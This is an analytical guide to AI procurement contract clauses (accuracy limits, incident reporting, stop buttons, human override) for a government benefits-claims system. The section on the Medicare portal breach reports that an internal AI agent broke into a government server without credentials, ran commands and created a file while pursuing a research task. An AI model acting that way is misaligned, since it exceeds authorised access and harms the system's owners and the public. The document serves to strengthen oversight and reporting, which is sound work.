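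The following term uses the Australian template's vocabulary and would catch the 2,000 errors.

1. A claim is an error if the AI System puts it in a different category from the one the Buyer's assessors choose under the Sorting Guide, using the same information.
2. Before Acceptance and every three months afterwards, the Buyer will run a test set of 2,000 typical claims and 500 urgent claims through the AI System. The AI System fails if it makes 30 or more errors on the typical claims or more than 25 on the urgent claims.
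3. Each month, the Buyer will check 2,000 claims chosen at random from those the AI System sorted that month. The AI System fails if 30 or more are errors.
4. Every three months, the Buyer will check 500 claims from each group listed in the Statement of Requirement. The AI System fails if more than 15 claims from any group are errors.
5. The Seller may inspect the claims checked under paragraphs 3 and 4 and dispute any error within 10 Business Days. A claim does not count as an error if the Buyer's information did not meet the input requirements in the Statement of Requirement.
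6. Each failure after Acceptance is a Service Level Failure. The Price for that month falls by 10% and the Seller must provide a Cure Plan. After three failures in any six months, the Buyer may terminate the Contract.

The metric in paragraph 1 needs a written guide because two assessors may sort the same claim differently. Assessors shouldn't see the system's answer before they sort a claim, since people tend to go along with a computer's suggestion. A second assessor could check the claims on which the first disagrees with the system.

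The test set has a separate error limit for urgent claims because overall accuracy can hide the worst mistakes. If 1,000 of the 100,000 monthly claims are urgent, a system that labels every claim as routine is 99% accurate and misses all the urgent ones. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 urgent claims, too few to measure reliably how often the system misses them. The agency should keep the correct answers to the test set secret and replace some of the claims from time to time.

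The threshold is based on a target error rate of 1%, which would produce about 20 errors in a sample of 2,000. The limit is 30 because a supplier that meets the target will sometimes exceed 20 errors by chance. With this limit, a system with a true error rate of 1% would fail about one month in 50, and one with a rate of 2% would fail about 19 months in 20. A sample of 200 would be much cheaper, but it would contain about two errors at the 1% rate and four at the 2% rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

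The 1% is a policy choice. The agency could start by measuring how often its own staff sort claims wrongly. If they wrongly sort 3% of claims, insisting on 1% might raise the price or put off good suppliers for little reason.

Checking a monthly sample of 2,000 claims takes about 167 hours at five minutes a claim, which is roughly the work of one full-time official. Checking every three months would take a third of the time, but the system could make 6,000 errors before anybody noticed.

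The limits for groups deal with errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose 5,000 of the monthly claims come from people who used an interpreter, and the system missorts 20% of them and no others. That is 1,000 errors, or 1% of all claims, so the system would probably pass the monthly check. Annexes C and D of the EU clauses require suppliers to document accuracy for particular groups where relevant, which would help a buyer set these limits. The Australian agency would have to ask for the figures.

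A price reduction has to be large enough to give the supplier a reason to fix the system. At 83 cents a claim, a refund for 2,000 wrongly sorted claims would be about A$1,700, which might well be less than the cost of the fix. A credit of ten percent of the monthly price would be about A$8,300. The credit doesn't compensate the agency for what the errors cost it, and under clause 33.2 the agency can still seek other remedies, although the credit reduces any damages for the same event.

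The agency should put the accuracy limits in both Item 36 and the Statement of Requirement, so that a failure to meet them counts as both a Fault and a Service Level Failure. Clause 33.3.3 excuses a failure to the extent that an event outside the supplier's reasonable control caused it, and the supplier could argue that a change made by the model developer is such an event. Numbered clauses outrank Item 36, so the agency should use Item 10 to state that the exception doesn't cover the developer's actions. The contract also needs a separate term on retesting after a model change.

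A buyer who starts from another template, such as the GovAI Coalition's agreement or the clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, can check it for the same elements.

### Why suppliers resist accuracy warranties

A supplier can't sensibly promise that every output will be accurate, because the outputs of AI systems vary, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. The term above applies to an error rate instead, and allows for both individual mistakes and bad luck in the sample. If outputs vary so much that the supplier can't predict the error rate even roughly, the agency would want to know that before it used the system on benefit claims.

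The other main objection is that buyers control the data and the prompts. An agency might redesign its claim form, scan documents badly or write confusing instructions for the model, and the supplier would be blamed. This objection is fair, but its strength depends on who configures the system. Under Use Case 1 the agency refines the system itself, so the supplier might reasonably promise accuracy only for the version it delivered, on an agreed test set. Under Use Case 2 the supplier configures the system, so the objection is much weaker.

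In either case, the parties can exclude claims that don't meet the input requirements, as paragraph 5 does. The test set also helps settle who is responsible. If the system still does well on the test set but badly on new claims, the cause is probably a change in the claims or the agency's forms. If it does badly on both, the model or its configuration is the more likely cause. GSA's final clause addresses shared control by requiring the contractor to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how a model is configured and deployed, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

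A supplier that uses another company's model may add that it can't promise what the developer won't promise to it. But the supplier chose the model and can test it before bidding, while the agency has no contract with the developer. The supplier can also charge more for the risk, or promise a lower figure that it is confident of meeting. A firm promise of 98% would be more useful to the agency than a promise of "reasonable efforts" towards perfection.

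If no supplier will agree to a figure, the agency can still use the second option in the template's optional testing clause (40.3 or 46.3), which lets it abandon the system after a trial without proving a breach. It must still pay whatever fell due before the testing completion date, so it shouldn't agree to pay for the first year in advance.

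## Getting incidents reported

An agency that checks a monthly sample of claims may go several weeks without noticing that its system has got worse. The supplier may find out earlier, for example because another customer complains or the model developer sends out a warning. A reporting clause obliges the supplier to pass this on. Whoever drafts one has to make five choices:

- what triggers a report
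- whose knowledge starts the clock
- how long the supplier has
- who receives the report
- what the report contains.

### Harm, hazards and wrong outputs

Clause 38.3 of the Australian template, which the Digital Transformation Agency publishes on its BuyICT website, covers off-the-shelf systems. It requires the supplier to notify the buyer immediately if the supplier "is aware or suspects" that an AI Incident has occurred or that an AI Hazard exists.

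The template's definition of an AI Incident covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", including injury, discrimination, infringement of rights, breach of law and disruption to government services. An AI Hazard is something that "could plausibly lead to an AI Incident".

If the claims system labels an urgent claim as routine and a family gets its money three weeks late, that is an AI Incident. If an assessor corrects the label the same day, nobody is harmed, but the fault behind the mistake is probably still a hazard, because the assessor might miss the next one.

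The hazard definition may be too broad to be useful. Any system with a known error rate of 1% could plausibly harm somebody, so it counts as a hazard from its first day. A supplier could give notice once, at the start, that the system sometimes makes mistakes, and later argue that it had reported the hazard. The agency can prevent this by stating the error rate it accepts and requiring a new notice whenever the supplier suspects the actual rate is higher.

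The template also has four optional reporting triggers. One applies when the system is "malfunctioning or producing incorrect or harmful AI Outputs", and another when it behaves in an unintended or unpredicted way that affects its outputs or a government service. The other two cover unlawful operation and circumstances the parties choose. If the buyer deletes all four, the supplier has to report strange outputs only if it judges that they could plausibly harm someone.

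The trigger for incorrect outputs, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it applies to even a single wrong output, so 2,000 wrongly sorted claims a month would mean about 67 notices a day. The agency would do better to set a threshold for errors under the trigger for chosen circumstances.

### The security definition in the GSA drafts

GSA's March draft covers any "confirmed or suspected incident", but takes its definition of an incident from federal information security law, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2). Under that law, an incident is an event that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", or one that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

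A wrong benefit decision doesn't fit the first part well. The agency could argue that wrong labels damage the integrity of its case records, but it authorised the system to write those labels.

A court would probably read "law" in the second part of the definition to mean information security law, because the word appears in a statute on that subject, next to security policies and rules on acceptable use. The second part still looks more likely than the first to cover wrong decisions, because they may violate benefits law and the definition refers simply to "law". A cautious contractor might report the 2,000 errors, but one that preferred not to would have a respectable argument.

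The March draft also required the contractor to let the government "report operational concerns without requiring incident classification". This helps an official who has already noticed errors, but it doesn't require the contractor to disclose any. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June revision left the 72-hour reporting requirement unchanged. A buyer with a contract from after 19 October should check the deadline and the definition in the final clause.

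### Reporting procedures in the EU clauses

Article 10 of the European Commission's high-risk clauses requires the supplier's quality management system to include "procedures related to the reporting of serious incidents". The clauses don't define a serious incident or require the supplier to tell the buyer about one, so a supplier could comply by having a procedure for reporting only to regulators. The supplier must hand over its quality management documents on request, so the buyer can at least read the procedure before an incident happens.

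Article 13 is more useful. If the supplier "considers or has reason to consider" that the system doesn't conform to the clauses, it must correct the problem immediately and inform the buyer. A blank Annex G weakens this duty too, because the supplier can decide that the system's accuracy is "appropriate" and that it has nothing to report.

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

The supplier may not know that its system is sorting claims wrongly. It sees the outputs, but the agency's assessors know the right answers. A duty that depends on the supplier's awareness may therefore never arise, even when there are many errors.

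The EU wording "has reason to consider" deals with this better than "is aware", because it also covers a supplier that had the evidence and didn't look at it. The Australian wording "suspects" falls between the two. Australia's clause 44.4, which applies to bespoke systems and systems the supplier configures, has no knowledge condition. The supplier must notify the buyer immediately "if" an incident has occurred or a hazard exists.

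On a strict reading, clause 44.4 puts the supplier in breach as soon as an unreported incident happens, even if nobody could have known about it. A court might well avoid that result by interpreting the clause to apply only when the supplier knows about the incident. The buyer could then be worse off than under clause 38.3, which expressly covers suspicion as well as knowledge. Copying "is aware or suspects" into clause 44.4 and adding "or ought reasonably to know" would remove the doubt.

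It is less clear whether the model developer's knowledge counts as the supplier's. In the Australian template, "Seller" includes the seller's personnel where the context requires, and personnel include people who work for a subcontractor. If the developer processes the agency's claims on its own servers, it is arguably a subcontractor, and what its engineers know may count as the supplier's knowledge. This argument is much weaker if the supplier only licenses the model and runs it itself. The definition also excludes the original vendor under one of the template's two reseller arrangements, so a reseller might truthfully say that it knew nothing.

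The reporting deadline in GSA's March draft ran from "discovery" of an incident, but the draft didn't specify whose discovery counted. Either the contractor or the service provider had to report, and the contractor was responsible for the service provider's compliance. A small company reselling a developer's model could therefore have missed the deadline before it heard of the incident.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

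| Text | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian template, AI incidents and hazards | Immediately | Buyer | None listed |
| Australian template, serious data breaches | Immediately, with a report within 72 hours by default | Buyer | None listed |
| GSA March draft | As soon as possible and within 72 hours, then daily updates | The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the contracting officer and other government contacts | Nature and scope, affected data, steps taken, timeline for a full fix, prevention |
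| EU high-risk clauses, article 13 | None for informing the buyer | Buyer | None listed |

If the system sorts 2,000 claims wrongly each month, a delay of 72 hours means about 200 more errors. Requiring notice "immediately" therefore looks better for the agency, but a deadline in hours is easier to enforce because it is clear when a notice is late. Under "immediately", a supplier could reasonably spend a few hours establishing that it has a problem, and might try to justify a few days.

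The GSA draft is the most helpful on what an incident report should contain. It requires the listed details only "to the extent known at the time", so a contractor can't delay reporting because its investigation is unfinished. The list suits a data breach, but for wrongly sorted claims the agency would also need to know when the errors began, how many claims they affected and which groups of claimants. Under the Australian template, the agency could ask for these details afterwards, because the supplier must comply with the agency's reasonable directions.

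GSA's daily updates would suit a week-long intrusion, but an accuracy problem that takes three months to fix would require about 90 of them, most with nothing new to report. If the draft conflicts with the incident procedures of FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, FedRAMP's procedures take precedence, so a contractor has to read both to find out which deadline applies.

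### What Article 73 of the AI Act adds

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises such products. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which in the claims example would usually be the supplier.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement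 or a critical infrastructure failure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

The 2,000 wrongly sorted claims would be reportable under Article 73 if, for example, the errors fell mainly on one ethnic group and amounted to unlawful discrimination. Random errors that only delayed some payments by a week probably wouldn't be. Any Article 73 report goes to the regulator, not the agency, so an agency that wants a copy should ask for one in the contract.

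Under Article 26, an agency that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must itself inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as decisions on public benefits. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably does little for a claims system before the later date. An agency that signs a three-year contract now would rely on the contract alone for about the first year.

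### Two events under each text

In the table below, the wrongly sorted claims delay some payments. In the data leak, a configuration mistake lets another customer of the supplier open 500 claimants' files.

| Text | 2,000 wrongly sorted claims | Leak of 500 files |
|---|---|---|
| Australian clause 38.3 (off-the-shelf) | Immediately, once the supplier knows or suspects that claimants have come to harm or plausibly could | Immediately under the security clauses |
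| Australian clause 44.4 (bespoke or supplier-configured) | Immediately, with no knowledge condition | Immediately under the security clauses |
| GSA drafts | Probably no report, unless a model change caused the errors | Within 72 hours, then daily |
| EU high-risk clauses | Only if the supplier has reason to think it has missed the required accuracy; no deadline | Only if the leak shows a breach of the cybersecurity requirements; no deadline |
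| EU legislation | Within 15 days to the regulator, if this is a serious incident and Article 73 applies | The supplier tells the agency without undue delay, and the agency normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority |

Every row covers the leak more clearly than it covers the errors. In Australia, three duties apply to the leak. Clause 24.3 requires immediate notice of a known or reasonably suspected Security Incident, which includes "any actual or suspected breach of security". If the unauthorised access is also a Cyber Attack, clause 22.3 requires the supplier to contact the buyer's representative "by phone or email, whichever is fastest". Clause 23.2 requires the supplier to notify the buyer immediately, and then send a report, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach that is notifiable under the Privacy Act.

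The last entry in the table comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK has kept the same basic rule in its own version. A British or European agency therefore has some protection even if its contract doesn't mention data leaks. Data protection law has no equivalent duty for a system that keeps data secure but sorts people's claims wrongly.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that acts through tools as well as producing text, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI, which ran the agent, told the government in September. Documents tabled in parliament in November show what happened in between, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline in Australian time.

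The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending, and it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It gained access and retrieved public and non-public data.

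OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company didn't contact Services Australia until 2.42am on 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

The email said that the model could run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing.

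Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12pm on 11 September during a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the government's cybersecurity coordinators learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

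The government made the breach public that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Hollingworth also reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Albanese later called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

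News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had no internal record of the incident for up to 54 of those days, then had a record for at least another 29 before it told the agency. The government took the last nine days to pass the news on.

### Whether a procurement clause would have applied

These model clauses would almost certainly not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Under all of them, a supplier owes notice because it is supplying something to a buyer. The agent was an internal OpenAI system, and Services Australia was its target.

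The answer might have been different if OpenAI had been selling Services Australia an unrelated product under the Australian template. The template's definition of a Security Incident includes "any circumstance that highlights any actual or potential security vulnerability", and isn't limited to the product in the contract. Clause 24.3 would arguably have required OpenAI to report the hole in the portal immediately, so by 12 August at the latest. The definition of an AI Incident is similarly broad, because it refers to "an AI System" rather than "the AI System" that the buyer is purchasing. OpenAI would have answered that a contract for one product doesn't govern the company's other activities, and a court might have agreed.

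If OpenAI's customer had been a different department, any notice would have gone to that department. If Services Australia had bought a system from a supplier that used an OpenAI model, the supplier couldn't have reported the breach, because it wouldn't have known about it.

None of these clauses would have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A reporting deadline may even give it a reason not to look for incidents. Only a duty to monitor would help, but the template's monitoring duties cover only the system the buyer is paying for.

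A contract clause could have improved the last stage, when OpenAI sent a report about a government server to an inbox for the public, where it waited. Contracts normally name a representative for each side, so a supplier with urgent news knows whom to call.

Only legislation can provide a remedy for people and agencies outside the contract. The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the incident and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers plan to go further, with a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age. But the legislation isn't due until 2027, so for now an Australian agency has only its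 contracts and existing law.

The planned law may not help the claims agency either, because a duty to report cybersecurity incidents wouldn't cover 2,000 wrongly sorted claims any better than the GSA drafts do.

### Too many reports or too few

An unnecessary report might take up an hour of an official's time. If nobody reports a problem with the claims system for a month, 2,000 claimants could get wrong or late decisions. On those numbers, the agency should accept many unnecessary reports to avoid missing one that matters.

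If a supplier sends 67 notices a day, officials will stop reading them carefully, and an important one could easily go unread. A supplier worried about liability might prefer this, since it could later prove that it had told the agency everything. The sensible response is to sort reports by urgency, with a phone call for serious harm, a written notice for a rise in the error rate, and a monthly list for individual mistakes.

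Suppliers also have reasons to underreport incidents. A report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Under clause 24.4 of the Australian template, the buyer may treat any failure to meet the security obligations in clause 24, including a late security report, as one the supplier can't remedy, which allows immediate termination. A supplier that discovers in March an incident it should have reported in January may therefore decide that reporting it is riskier than staying silent.

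The agency can reduce this temptation by agreeing that a report isn't an admission of fault, and that it won't terminate the contract just because a report was late if the supplier came forward on its own. The agency should keep the right to terminate if it learns of the incident from somebody else.

Reports also need to reach someone who can handle them. The GovAI Coalition publishes a template AI incident response plan for this purpose. In Australia, 82% of the central government bodies in one set of self-assessments said they had an incident response plan, according to ANAO, the national audit office, but this doesn't show whether the plans work. Services Australia had a working process for outside reports in September 2026, and it still took a day and a half for someone to read one. An agency could test its own process by asking the supplier to send a practice report one weekend.

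### Sharing reports between agencies

If ten agencies used the same claims system and one discovered that it mislabels handwritten forms, the other nine would want to know that day.

Clause 25.2 of the Australian template lets a buyer tell other Commonwealth agencies about an incident, because it allows the buyer to share the supplier's confidential information with any Commonwealth body under the main public finance law. But the clause doesn't require the buyer to share anything, and it doesn't specify where to send the information. It also doesn't clearly cover sharing with state governments, which run many similar services, although a separate exception for "public accountability purposes" might allow it.

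The hazard definition can also require reporting. Once the supplier knows about the handwriting fault, it knows of a circumstance that could plausibly cause harm at the other nine agencies, so it must immediately notify each one whose contract includes the Australian clause. This duty is probably the best argument for keeping the hazard trigger despite its breadth, since the GSA and EU clauses have no equivalent.

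Under GSA's March draft, CISA would get a copy of every incident report and could spot the same problem at several agencies. But it would receive reports of security incidents, and probably not of wrong decisions. The draft also barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential information unless the law specifically required it. It defined "Government" broadly enough that sharing between federal agencies may not count as disclosure, but a nervous official could easily read the rule as a reason to keep quiet.

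The nine days in the Medicare case show that agencies can be slow to share information even when no contract hinders them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* has separate parts on companies' reporting obligations and on information sharing between agencies. A central purchasing body would be well placed to collect AI incident reports because it already knows which agencies bought which system.

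### A reporting term for the claims system

The following term could go in Item 10 of a contract based on the Australian template, alongside clause 38.3 or 44.4.

1. The Seller must phone the Buyer's duty officer within four hours if it knows or suspects that the AI System is causing serious harm to claimants or exposing Buyer Data.
2. The Seller must notify the Buyer in writing within 72 hours if it knows, suspects or ought reasonably to know that:
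   - more than 1.5% of the claims sorted in any week are errors; or
   - a fault found by another customer or the model developer may affect the AI System.
3. The Seller must list all other errors it knows of in a monthly report.
4. A report under paragraph 1 or 2 must state, as far as the Seller knows, what happened, when it began, whether it is continuing, how many claims and which groups of claimants it affects, which version of the model was in use and how the Seller found out. The Seller must update the report within 24 hours of learning anything that materially changes it.
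5. The Seller must require the model developer to tell it within 24 hours about any fault or security incident that may affect the AI System.
6. A report is not an admission of liability. The Buyer may share it with any other public body.
7. Clause 38.3 or 44.4 continues to apply, but the Seller does not breach it by reporting an event within the time that this term allows.

The 1.5% in paragraph 2 matches the limit of 30 errors in a sample of 2,000, so both sides can use the same standard. The numbered clause still sets the deadline as "immediately", so without paragraph 7 the supplier would face two deadlines for the same event.

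Suppliers are most likely to resist paragraph 5. A large developer may refuse to change its standard terms for a customer whose contract is worth A$1 million a year. If so, the agency could settle for requiring the supplier to forward any warning the developer publishes or sends to it, within 24 hours of receiving it. That would not protect the agency if the developer kept an incident to itself, as OpenAI did for at least 29 days.

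## Stopping the system and overriding its output

Once the claims agency knows that its system is sorting claims wrongly, somebody has to be able to act the same day, whether by overriding a single label or halting the whole system. The supplier, or the model developer behind it, may also be able to bar the agency from using the system for a particular purpose.

A contract can grant one of these powers and leave out the others.

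| Text | Who can override one output | Who can halt the system | Who can refuse a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses | The people assigned to oversight | The same people, with a stop button or similar procedure | No rule |
| Australian template (off-the-shelf) | The buyer's staff, but only in an optional paragraph about guidance | The buyer; the supplier must also stop the system after an incident or hazard | No rule in the AI clauses |
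| GSA drafts | The government, through an unspecified "means" | The government, through the same "means" | The March draft barred refusals based on the supplier's own policies; the June draft dropped the bar |

The clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a British body, provide for an off switch. UK data protection law also lets people ask for human intervention when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. That right belongs to the claimant, and it probably wouldn't apply to a system that only sorts claims for an assessor to decide. A buyer who starts from the GovAI Coalition's agreement should check for each of the three powers separately, because a general promise of "human oversight" may cover only the first.

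### The EU stop button

Article 7 of the European Commission's high-risk clauses requires the supplier to build in oversight measures before delivery. The people assigned to oversight must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". They must also be able to interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions.

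The article doesn't specify whether these people work for the agency or the supplier. It also requires the measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier could argue that a system that merely sorts claims needs fewer of them.

Article 7 also has a drafting gap, because it refers to "either one or both of the following types of measures" but doesn't list two types. The wording comes from article 14 of the AI Act, which covers measures the provider builds into the system and measures the provider identifies for its customer to carry out, such as training staff. The model clauses describe only the first type. An agency that wants help planning its own measures should ask for it in Annex F, which is meant for the detailed measures. The Commission made that annex optional and left it blank.

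Annex F is also the place to define a "safe state". In a factory, this usually means the machine stops moving. But a claims system could stop and still leave 3,000 unsorted claims in a queue that nobody at the agency can open, which wouldn't be safe for the claimants.

### The Australian duty to stop at once

Clause 38.4 of the template on Australia's BuyICT website is stronger. The system must contain a circuit breaker that can stop it immediately, either when the buyer instructs the supplier or through a tool the buyer can access, so an official can stop the system without waiting for the supplier.

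The second part of the clause is riskier. If the supplier "becomes aware of an AI Incident or AI Hazard", it must stop the system immediately and notify the buyer, who has no veto.

Suppose the supplier learns that the system is sorting 2% of claims wrongly, or about 67 a day. This is a hazard, so the supplier turns the system off. If assessors see claims only after the system has sorted them, the halt delays all of the roughly 3,300 claims the agency receives each day, affecting about 50 times as many people as the errors did. Some of them will be families with no other income, and the system would have sorted most of their claims correctly.

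The broad definition of a hazard may cover any known error rate. If it does, the clause literally requires the supplier to turn the system off as soon as it starts running. Nobody would apply the clause this way, so the supplier has to guess when the agency actually wants the system stopped.

Stopping is clearly right in other cases. If the system is exposing claimants' files or rejecting claims without human review, every extra hour does damage that the agency may be unable to undo. Whether to stop depends on whether the fault or the halt does more harm. The agency can judge that much better than the supplier because it knows which payments are due that week and how many assessors are on duty.

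The supplier also has a financial reason to hesitate, because stopping the system overnight could make it miss its uptime target and owe a service credit for doing what clause 38.4 requires. The clause also has no rule on who decides when the system can restart.

The clauses cover overriding an output much less thoroughly than stopping the system. Clause 39.1 requires the supplier to make sure that humans can oversee the system effectively and that the supplier's own oversight staff understand the system's limits. Only an optional paragraph requires the supplier to give the buyer's staff the information they need to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The agency buying the claims system should keep that paragraph, because its assessors are the ones who see the wrong labels.

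### Oversight in the GSA drafts

GSA's March draft required the contractor to give the government "a means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. A stop button would satisfy this, but a contractor could argue that a support email address does too. The draft set no time limit for stopping the system and didn't require a fallback for doing the work while it is off.

GSA was more precise about what an overseer should see. A system that reasoned in steps, looked up documents or worked as an agent had to summarise the steps between input and output, including the main decision points, which model handled the request and why, and the sources used, with links and excerpts. An assessor could then catch some errors much more easily, for example if the system had missed the second page of a letter, which mentioned an eviction notice. But a language model's summary of its own steps can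 also be wrong, so a tidy explanation doesn't prove that the label is right.

The June draft kept these duties, according to Pullin and colleagues, and suppliers objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies building on somebody else's model can't compel the developer to disclose intermediate steps. This is a fair point about the model's internal reasoning, but a weaker one about the supplier's own part of the process. Whether or not the developer cooperates, the claims supplier can record which documents it sent to the model, which version processed them and what label it returned.

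Both drafts also restrict the contractor's staff from viewing government data. The June version calls for processing "without human content review" during normal operations, and the Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether this prohibits checks for safety or quality. If it does, the contractor's staff can't read the claims to see whether the labels are right, and the American agency would have to budget for government officials to do all the reviewing. The Australian template, by contrast, expects the supplier's staff to watch for anomalies.

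### Whether reviewers catch errors

An override is only useful if the person who holds it notices the mistake, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All of the doctors had completed AI training and were free to ignore ChatGPT's advice.

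Experience reduces the effect of wrong suggestions but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

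*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and the extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An agency that makes its assessors fill in a form for every override should therefore expect fewer overrides. The experiment also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

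Evidence from the public sector is more encouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They did not find that people followed a prediction more closely when it came from an algorithm than when the same prediction came from a human expert. This doesn't show that officials catch errors, since they may defer too much to both.

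*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could also see other information about each family, which probably helped.

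This last study is the closest to the claims system, because its subjects were trained officials doing their normal jobs. Whether its result carries over depends on how much the assessors see and how long they have. If they did only as well as the experienced radiologists, they would miss nearly 1,100 of the 2,000 wrong labels each month. That figure is a rough warning, because assessing benefit claims differs from reading mammograms, and an agency should measure its own.

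Time is the harder problem. Checking all 100,000 claims at five minutes each would take about 50 full-time officials, who would cost far more than the A$83,000 a month the agency pays for the system. Five officials would have about 30 seconds for each claim.

### Whether oversight clauses shift blame

Some critics think oversight clauses are worse than useless. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because officials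 can point to the human who is supposedly in charge.

The Australian template shows how this could happen in a contract. Clause 38.5 requires the supplier to ensure that the system doesn't discriminate or cause harm, but the duty doesn't apply to the extent that the buyer "contributes to" the breach. If an assessor with 30 seconds to spare misses a wrong label, the supplier could argue that the agency contributed. (The exception for off-the-shelf systems actually refers to clause 44.6.1, which belongs to the other set of clauses and which the buyer is supposed to delete. A careful drafter would correct the reference.)

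Defenders of oversight clauses can reply that deleting them wouldn't help the assessor, because the system would still produce wrong labels and nobody would have a clear right to change them. The Allegheny staff also show that officials can use an override well when they have other information. Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions either, and proposes that an agency must show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting a system.

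Both sides could accept a clause that requires measuring how well oversight works. Green's criticism seems right about an agency that gives five officials 100,000 claims to check and calls this a safeguard, but it applies much less to one that knows what share of errors its assessors catch and buys a more accurate system if that share is too low.

### A stopping and override term for the claims system

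The following term could go in Item 10 of a contract based on the Australian template.

1. The Buyer's duty officer or deputy may stop the AI System at any time, for all claims or for one group of claims, through the stop control or by phoning the Seller. The Seller must carry out a phoned instruction within one hour.
2. The Seller may stop the AI System without an instruction only if it is exposing Buyer Data or causing serious harm to claimants, and must phone the duty officer at the same time. This paragraph replaces the duty to stop in clause 38.4.2.
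3. A stopped AI System must leave every unsorted claim in a queue that the Buyer's assessors can open and sort by hand. The Seller may restart it only with the duty officer's written approval.
4. Before Acceptance and every six months afterwards, the parties will stop the AI System for four hours on a working day while assessors sort new claims by hand.
5. An assessor may override any label in one step, without approval. The AI System must record the original label, the new label, the time and the version of the model. The Seller must give the Buyer this record every month.
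6. An assessor's failure to override an error does not reduce the Seller's obligations.
7. Time stopped under this term does not count as downtime.

Paragraph 1 names the people who can stop the system, because an official who is unsure of their authority will probably wait for a meeting. They need a deputy because faults can happen while they are on leave. One hour should be soon enough, since the system sorts only about 140 claims in that time, of which about three would be wrong at an error rate of 2%. If the system is leaking data, the duty officer can use the stop control instead of phoning. Stopping only one group of claims is useful when, for example, the system can't read handwriting but handles typed forms well.

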